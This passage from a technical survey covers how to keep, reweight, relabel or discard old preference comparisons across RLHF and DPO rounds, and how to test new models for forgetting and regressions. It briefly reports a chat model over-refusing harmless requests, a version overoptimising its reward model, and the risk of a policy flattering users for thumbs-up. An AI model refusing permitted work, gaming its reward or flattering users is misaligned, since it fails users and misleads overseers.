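A user who once wanted short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be accurate. Discounting old comparisons by age weakens their evidence about accuracy as well as length. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting only the evidence that has become wrong.

PEARL chooses among answers that existing language models have written, using a small network to predict how a given user will rate each one. Like the theory of iterative preference learning discussed earlier, it keeps a matrix $A$ that records which features past data have covered. Its uncertainty about an answer with features $g$ is $\sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$, which normally only shrinks as data accumulate. PEARL lets it grow again. When the network's prediction $\hat r$ misses the actual rating $r$ by more than its recent average error for that user, PEARL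 makes the update

$$A^{-1}\leftarrow A^{-1}+\eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,g g^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. This restores uncertainty along the features of the answer that caused the surprise and leaves confidence in unrelated features intact. PEARL then tries more answers with the uncertain features. A cap keeps uncertainty from rising above its starting level.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy show that if preferences change along $s$ of $d$ directions and confidence is about equal in all of them, uniform forgetting adds $d/s$ times as much uncertainty as necessary. With 128 directions, five of which change, it adds about 26 times as much as necessary.

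A test of PEARL used PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people of answers from 21 language models, and reversed all the ratings of half the users after initial training. The answers PEARL then chose had an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same method without restored uncertainty averaged 0.616, and the best sliding window averaged 0.560, barely above the 0.542 from choosing at random. A model that never updated scored 0.541. When three quarters of users changed, that model's score fell to 0.480, clearly worse than random choice.

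This is only weak evidence for selective forgetting in preference training. Reversing a user's ratings changes all of that user's preferences at once, so the experiment doesn't test users who change their minds about length but not accuracy. PEARL also retrains its network on at most the 2,000 most recent observations, so it discards old data by age even though it forgets confidence selectively. The experiment didn't use these ratings to train a policy to write new answers.

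The idea still suggests a sensible way to handle stored comparisons after a change in guidelines. A team could train a reward model on the new batch and look for old pairs where it scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. If most of these conflicts involve length, the team can relabel or drop those pairs and keep the rest. People should check a sample first, because the new reward model may be unreliable on old answers unlike those in the new batch.

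### Keeping labels compatible

Avoiding conflicting labels is easier than repairing them. Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines mostly stable, but adjusted them after version 12 of their chat model used too many emojis. They also changed the training data mix, and emoji use returned to a more moderate level in versions 13 to 15.

The team may also have protected old labels by the way it generated pairs for annotators. It filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from relying too heavily on these features. If few labels depend on emojis, few become wrong when the team changes its mind about emojis. But a reward model trained on such pairs also learns less about emojis where they do matter.

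Nie and colleagues also track how often features such as emojis and stock phrases appear in preferred and rejected answers. Comparing these rates between batches could reveal drift early. For example, if preferred answers had more emojis than rejected ones in September but fewer in December, either the standard for judging answers or the model's writing style changed.

### When the prompts no longer match use

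Prompts can become outdated even if every label is still correct. The clearest evidence is the A/B test described earlier, in which Nie and colleagues got more engagement from reinforcement learning on recent prompts than on older ones. They don't report a margin of error for this result.

The test didn't involve old comparisons, so it doesn't show that old prompts would harm a reward model or DPO as much. Newer prompts may have helped because users' interests had changed, or because the conversations were more like those the current model would have.

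If only the mix of topics has changed, a team can keep its old comparisons and reweight them by multiplying the loss on each pair by its topic's share of current use divided by that topic's share of the old data. If coding requests made up 10% of the prompts in an old batch but are now 40% of use, coding pairs get a weight of 4 and all others about 0.67. This needs no new labels, but with these uneven weights, 10,000 pairs carry only about as much information as 5,000 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't help with topics that the old data don't cover.

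Matching the data too closely to current use would be a mistake, though, because a model still needs examples of rare topics such as dangerous requests or rhyming verse. Setting a minimum share of the data for each important topic keeps those examples in.

### When the answers no longer resemble the policy's

Early work on learning from human comparisons already discarded old labels. In Atari experiments in 2017, people compared short video clips of an agent's play, and a reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. The stated reason was to give new labels enough weight once the total became large, since they could reflect a shift in the distribution. People gave about 5,500 labels per game, so almost half were out of use by the end. The ablation tests didn't include a run that kept every label, so the benefit of discarding old ones is unknown.

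In those experiments, when all the labels came from the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Fresh answers aren't always better training data for language models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with two rounds of DPO, using either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs of the model's own answers. They relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM, the same reward model that judged the models' own answers. The table shows length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

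| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed pairs, then fixed pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed pairs, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then fixed pairs | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

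Llama 3 improved more in every case when trained on its own answers than on fixed pairs, which fits Meta's choice to use mostly recent pairs for its DPO. Zephyr did best when trained first on fixed pairs and then on its own answers. Phi-2's scores hardly changed, so the apparent advantage of fixed pairs for that model may be partly chance.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so it first needs varied examples to learn what judges like. After that, it benefits more from high-quality answers. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback pairs. In a second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared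 with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr's own answers added 12.5 points in that round, so a close match to the policy may help beyond quality alone.

Sun and colleagues decide which stage a model is in by having the judge compare the model's answers with the fixed ones. If the model's answers win more than half the time, it should train on them. They won about 62% of comparisons for Llama 3 at the start, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The rule predicted the better data in most cases but failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then won 58% of the time, yet training on the fixed pairs improved it more. Its answers won only 46% on a measure that adjusts for length, so the judge may have caused the error by favouring long answers.

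These results are limited evidence about earlier rounds. The UltraFeedback answers came from a variety of other models. A team's own first-round answers come from a weaker version of the same model, so they may offer neither the variety that helped Zephyr nor the quality that helped Llama 3.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They collected five answers of different quality to each UltraFeedback prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred answer was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected answer varied.

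This is partly because DPO can become much like ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When the rejected answers come from the policy being trained and $\beta$ is small, all pairs have a gradient weight of about one half. The push away from the rejected answers then averages to zero, because the average gradient of $\log\pi$ over a policy's own samples is always zero. This leaves mostly the push towards the preferred answers. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6, and fine-tuning on only the preferred answers scored 35.8.

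In DPO, an old pair becomes outdated mainly when the model can write a better answer than the preferred one. A team can test for this by sampling new answers to the old prompts and having a judge compare them with the old preferred answers. If a new answer is better, it can replace the old one.

Pan and colleagues also mixed 10% or 20% on-policy data into fixed data. When the fixed data had good preferred answers, this raised the score from 34.5 to about 39. When the preferred answers were poor, it raised the score only from 25.8 to between 27 and 28. A small share of fresh data can help when the older pairs are good, but it doesn't make up for poor ones. They didn't test shares above 20%, so the experiment doesn't show whether mostly fresh data would have done better.

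### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in cost and in what a team has to assume.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel with people | One new judgement per pair | The prompts and answers are still useful |
| Relabel with a model | Computing time | The model judges old answers by the current standard |
| Discount by age | Less effective data | Older comparisons are less valid, whatever their subject |
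| Filter | A test to run on every pair | The test recognises bad pairs without removing rare topics |
| Discard | All the information in the old pairs | The newest batch covers everything that matters |

Relabelling everything by hand is rarely worth it. With five batches of 10,000 comparisons, a team would need 40,000 judgements to relabel the first four. For a similar amount of work, it could collect 40,000 new comparisons with current prompts and answers as well as current labels. Relabelling makes more sense for pairs that are hard to replace, such as red-teaming conversations, or when a new guideline affects only a small group of pairs that the team can identify.

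A model can relabel the whole collection cheaply, as PairRM did for Sun and colleagues. This makes the labels consistent but copies any of the model's mistakes into every batch.

Filtering out pairs with poor answers suits DPO better than reward modelling, for the reasons given earlier. But it can remove too many hard prompts, as Meta's code filter for Llama 3 did. Teams should therefore check which prompts a filter removes and sample new answers to those they want to keep.

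In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) instead train the policy to cope with a range of possible shifts in preferences. This could help a team that can't tell which comparisons are out of date, but the method doesn't use the dates of the labels even when the team knows them.

Discounting is the easiest remedy to apply too broadly. If weights halve each round, a first-round red-teaming comparison has only about 6% of its original weight by the fifth round, even if people would still judge it the same way. A team that has changed its rules on length should discount the comparisons in which length determined the preference and keep the weight of the safety data unchanged.

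## Testing a new round for forgetting and regressions

Whichever comparisons a team keeps, it still has to test the new model for regressions. The model may have lost an earlier preference, a skill that no comparison covers, or its appeal to users, and no single test detects all three. Missing data also isn't always the cause of a regression. Meta trained its social chat reward models on every batch and still deployed a version of the chat model that users engaged with less.

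### Four checks

The easiest check uses comparisons set aside from every round. For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, about 1% of everything it collected. A team has to do this before training, because testing a model on pairs it has already learned from gives a biased result. If prompts recur between rounds, the team should set aside every comparison for each held-out prompt.

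Scoring each batch separately is more useful than pooling them, because it shows which round's preferences have weakened. With 1,000 pairs and accuracy around 65%, one model's score has a margin of error of about three points. If two models disagree on only a tenth of the same 1,000 pairs, the margin for the difference in their scores is about two points. The team may want a lower score on an old batch if its guidelines have changed. Current annotators should therefore judge some of the old test pairs again before the team treats the drop as a regression.

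Fixed pairs don't test what the new model writes, so the second check compares answers from the old and new models to new prompts. Meta did this for Llama 2 with almost no extra work by sampling from both versions in the next round of annotation. Nie and colleagues ran separate comparisons of their chat models before the public launch. Annotators talked to two versions at once and picked the better answer at each turn. A random choice then decided which answer to continue with, so that the conversation's history didn't favour either model.

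Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a slow decline. If every version wins 49% of the time against the one before, 1,000 comparisons per round are too few to distinguish any single result from a tie. After five rounds, the newest version would win only about 45% of the time against the first, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds. Occasionally comparing the newest version with a much older one would catch this decline.

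An overall win rate also barely reflects changes in rare skills. If 1% of prompts ask for poems and the new model's win rate on them drops from 50% to 20%, the overall win rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. In Nie and colleagues' pre-launch tests, annotators preferred each version to the previous one, with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. Yet the share of answers that violated a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in version 4 to 22.2% in version 5, and wrongful refusals peaked around versions 5 and 6, when the model refused more than 30% of harmless internal requests. Separate measurements revealed both problems, and later versions largely corrected them.

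The third check, capability tests, uses tasks with known answers. On the programming test MBPP, version 7 of the chat model scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the official Llama 3 70B model. On the mathematics test MATH, it scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0%. Its scores were lower even though Meta kept Llama 3.1's data in the training mix. Most capability scores were stable or rising between versions 2 and 7, so comparing successive rounds would not have revealed the full loss. A team also needs to compare each new version with the model it started from.

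The last check scores the new model's answers with a reward model that the policy didn't train against. For Llama 2, Meta used a more general reward model trained on public datasets and saw no sign that its own reward model had diverged from human preferences. Nie and colleagues used one reward model that scores single answers to guide reinforcement learning, and another that compares two answers, only for evaluation. They trained both on the same comparisons, so the two may share the same mistakes. Even before launch, their reward models estimated each version's win rate over its predecessor at 53.6% to 57.6%, several points above what annotators reported.

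### How a second DPO run changes earlier preferences

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective, then on a second, and tested the model on held-out pairs for both objectives after each stage. It trained only LoRA adapters, small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters as the model. The second stage started from the first stage's model, kept that model as the reference, and used none of the first stage's data. This setup resembles that of a team that trains only on its newest batch and updates the reference model every round.

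The experiments used four public datasets, each with two objectives, and trained models on the objectives in both orders. The table shows how well each model retained its first objective. The margin is the average DPO margin, always measured against the original model. The percentages are the share of pairs on which training strengthened the preference for the right answer, so 50% means no overall effect.

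| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin, before and after second stage | Share strengthened, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
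| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The largest loss was in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where training on harmlessness after helpfulness removed 69% of the helpfulness margin. In the reverse order, the harmlessness margin fell by only 24%. Harmlessness was retained even better in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs provide a very strong signal by contrasting a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer.

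With UltraFeedback, the second stage improved the first objective. The two objectives overlap so much that training on instruction following alone had already strengthened 84.3% of the honesty pairs. Successive rounds under stable guidelines probably resemble this case. A round that targets a new weakness, such as one with only red-teaming conversations, is more like HH-RLHF.

Some of the losses did not show up in the averages. When training on PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness followed training on helpfulness, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but the share of strengthened pairs fell by ten percentage points. Large gains on some pairs outweighed smaller losses on many others, so a team tracking only the average would have recorded an improvement. When training on helpfulness followed training on harmlessness in HH-RLHF, the average log-probability margin per token on harmlessness fell by only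 0.013, because 47.5% of the pairs improved while most of the others got worse.

The researchers also sorted pairs by how strongly the model preferred the right answer after the first stage. On HH-RLHF helpfulness, the quarter with the strongest preference lost the most from harmlessness training (0.093 per token), while the quarter with the weakest hardly changed. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high margins tend to have lower ones next time. But on UltraFeedback honesty, the quarter with the strongest preference gained 1.027 and the quarter with the weakest gained only 0.019, which regression to the mean can't explain.

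The losses don't seem to come from the two objectives pulling the model in opposite directions. Their gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between −0.007 and +0.028 in each of the eight runs, whereas directly opposed gradients would have a similarity near −1. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers took five to eight measurements per run on a small fixed batch, and noise in such gradients can hide a modest conflict.

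They also found that the second stage moved the adapter's weights almost at right angles to the first-stage weights. This is much less informative, because the first-stage weights were still mostly random numbers from initialisation. Their norm was about 49 in every run, which is what the usual random initialisation of these adapters would give before any training.

If the objectives don't oppose each other, one model should be able to learn both, and training on old pairs could maintain the first objective without much harm to the second. The researchers name no longer seeing the old data as one possible cause of forgetting, but they didn't test this by mixing some of the first dataset into the second stage. They also used only one model and one random seed, so the smaller changes in the table may be due to chance.

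### Why fresh answers may make replay less necessary

The main reason to replay old data is to stop new training from damaging what the model has already learned. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that training does much less damage when the model learns from its own current answers. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, including two safety tests.

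The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. Fine-tuning used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares the scores of several answers from the model being trained.

| Target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
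| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, learned less but also forgot much less than fine-tuning did. The difference in forgetting therefore most likely comes from the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas fine-tuning on another model's answers has to raise the probability of unfamiliar text and may lower the probability of unrelated behaviour.

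Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which old knowledge and a new task are two peaks of a distribution. If the policy has only one peak, reinforcement learning forgets slightly more than fine-tuning, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64. If the policy has two peaks, one for each, fine-tuning loses 0.12 and reinforcement learning loses almost nothing. The explanation therefore depends on language models keeping old and new behaviour fairly separate, which is plausible but hard to check.

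Refreshing the answers periodically, rather than at every update, can be enough to limit forgetting. With two Qwen models, Chen and colleagues sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data and fine-tuned on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. When they sampled only once, from the starting model, forgetting remained severe. A team that collects comparisons on its latest model and continues training from it does something similar to the periodic refresh. It may need little replay to protect old skills, and adding answers from much older policies would make its data less on-policy.

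But the resemblance to preference rounds is limited. Chen and colleagues scored answers automatically as right or wrong, so their reward had none of the errors of a reward model or a human judge. They measured skills outside the current task, which is closer to testing capabilities than earlier preferences. They didn't test DPO, and a preference round may involve far more updates between refreshes than one pass through their data. The result also applies less to a team that restarts from the original model each round, as with Llama 2's third version, because the latest policy's answers are off-policy for that model.

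Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting in vision-language models trained on a sequence of recent and varied reasoning tasks. They attribute the forgetting to changes in the model's behavior on earlier tasks' prompts, which the KL penalty misses because it covers only the current task's prompts. A team can detect these changes by measuring the KL divergence on a fixed set of old prompts, even if it doesn't train on them.

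Replay can also use fresh answers. The method in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer prompts from past tasks, keeps the model's most confident answers, and mixes them into the next task's data. When the researchers instead filled the replay set with low-reward answers from the same pool, the model forgot more than with ordinary replay of the original answers.

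*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-generated replay eliminated forgetting in a much smaller test. A 2-million-parameter model learned, one after another, four simple operations on three-digit numbers, such as adding and sorting. It could produce near-perfect copies of its old training data, which is much harder for open-ended conversation. The equivalent for preference data is the middle course described earlier, keeping old prompts and replacing their answers.

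### Earlier methods for learning preferences in sequence

CPPO and COPR are earlier methods for teaching a model new preferences without retraining it on all the old data. Their published tests are among the few that directly measure what a model loses in plain sequential training.

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) modifies PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. It keeps no old comparisons, but penalises the squared difference between the log-probabilities that the new and previous policies give to an answer. Among answers the policy often writes, the penalty is strong for those that earn a high reward, to preserve them, and weaker for those that earn a low reward, so that the policy can unlearn them. Answers with both low probability and low reward have little effect on either preservation or unlearning.

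The researchers first trained on summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, then on summaries of posts about 28 other subjects. A larger reward model, trained on the human preferences for both tasks, scored the results.

| Method | Score on first task after learning it | Final score on both tasks | Loss on first task from learning the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on each task in turn | 2.63 | 2.50 | 0.14 |
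| PPO, retrained on both tasks | 2.63 | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| CPPO | 3.18 | 3.21 | −0.16 |

CPPO's negative loss means that its score on the first task rose after training on the second. But most of its advantage over plain PPO had appeared after the first task, when there was nothing to forget, so CPPO seems mainly to optimise better and more stably. That may also be why it beat retraining on all the data, which used plain PPO. The difference between the two PPO runs is a better guide to the value of old data, and it is small compared with the reported spread of the results.

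The experiment also measured forgetting in a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. After training on the first task, the model agreed with 74.4% of that task's test comparisons. Further training on the second task alone reduced this to 69.7%. With a penalty on changing weights that mattered for the first task, agreement fell only to 72.0%, and accuracy on the second task was almost the same as without the penalty. Meta's cumulative reward models, by contrast, became slightly more accurate on their older batches on average. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a loss of nearly five points is a good reason not to continue training a reward model on new comparisons alone.

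COPR keeps a small set of old examples. For each one, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, store the relative probabilities that the ideal policy for that task would give to its answers:

$$P_t^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The sum runs over the stored answers to the prompt, and $A_t$ is a limited score based on how people ranked them. When the policy learns a later task, COPR penalises it for moving further from these probabilities than it was at the start of that task, and adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. COPR gives the policy a finite target, whereas DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers in an old pair each time that pair is reused.

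A 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer questions, then to summarise posts, then to continue film reviews positively. On a scale from 0 to 1, COPR averaged 0.778 across the three tasks, compared with 0.758 for DPO with 5% of the old data and 0.742 for CPPO. Retraining with RLHF on all three tasks averaged about 0.786. The COPR paper attributes the gap between CPPO and full retraining to forgetting in CPPO's reward model.

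In an ablation, COPR without any constraint from earlier tasks averaged 0.712, with backward transfer of −0.056. Ordinary replay of the old examples raised these to 0.752 and −0.025, and the full method reached 0.778 and −0.019. Replay alone therefore accounted for about 60% of the gain in the average. These three tasks differ much more than successive rounds for one assistant usually do, so replay would probably help less across such rounds.

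### A regression without discarded comparisons

Version 12 of Meta's chat model shows that a policy can regress even when its reward model has trained on all the old comparisons. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, while the share of users who engaged barely changed (+0.05%).

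Nie and colleagues blame overoptimisation. The two win rates should have been a warning, because a model that wins easily on the prompts closest to its training and loses on others has probably learned something that doesn't generalise. A real improvement might be larger on some prompts than on others, but it shouldn't turn into a loss.

Meta then capped reward model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a sign of overfitting. Partly because of version 12, it also decided not to use predictions of user behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a policy could raise that score by flattering them.

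Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limits, and engagement started rising again. But the exact limits are based on a single clear failure among eight versions and depend on Meta's own reward models. Another team should compare its reward model's win rates with human judgements or A/B tests for several past versions before choosing a limit.

Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, but version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so counting emojis would not have distinguished the good version from the bad one. A rise in emojis can also have a source other than the preference data. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations, so the fix was to clean up the prompts.

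### Three runs to find the cause

A team that sees a regression can test whether its choice of data is responsible by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for iterative DPO. With five batches of 10,000 comparisons, the team would train one model on the newest batch, one on all 50,000 comparisons, and one on 2,000 comparisons from each batch. In DPO these models are the policies themselves, while in RLHF they are reward models, and the team then trains a policy against each with identical settings. All three runs need the same starting weights, reference model and learning-rate schedule.

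They also need the same number of updates. If every run stops after 10,000 comparisons, the run with all the data will have used only a random fifth of it, which makes it practically the same as the equal-sized mixture. The team should instead continue every run until the all-data run has finished one full pass, by which time the runs on the two smaller sets will have finished five. Because five passes may cause overfitting, the team should also save and test each model after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 comparisons. After 10,000, the all-data and mixture runs should differ only by chance, so comparing them gives an early idea of how noisy the results are. Repeating each run with two more random seeds would give a better estimate.

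The team can then apply the four checks to every model, with people making the final comparisons on new prompts.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The newest-batch model loses old skills or preferences, and the other two keep them | The newest batch no longer covers them | Keep or refresh some old data on those subjects |
| The all-data model is best, and the other two are about equal | The amount of data matters more than its age | Keep everything, or collect larger batches |
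| The newest-batch model is best on current prompts | Old answers or labels are doing harm | Have people judge a sample of old pairs again |
| All three regress in the same way | The cause probably lies outside the choice of batches | Check the reward model, prompts, starting weights and amount of training |
| Differences are no larger than those between seeds | The choice of batches has no measurable effect here | Use the cheapest rule |

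Results may match two rows at once. If the newest-batch model writes the best answers to current prompts but has lost an old skill, the team should try reducing the share of old data in the mixture below 80%.

A team should start all three runs from the weights it normally starts training from. Starting from the latest policy measures how quickly the model trained on the newest batch forgets the older batches, while starting from the original model measures what that model can learn from the old data.

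If the newest-batch model loses an old skill, the team can do a fourth run that also includes the old prompts with newly labelled answers, much like the test suggested earlier for Llama 2's poems. If the skill returns, the team can keep the old prompts and discard the old answers.
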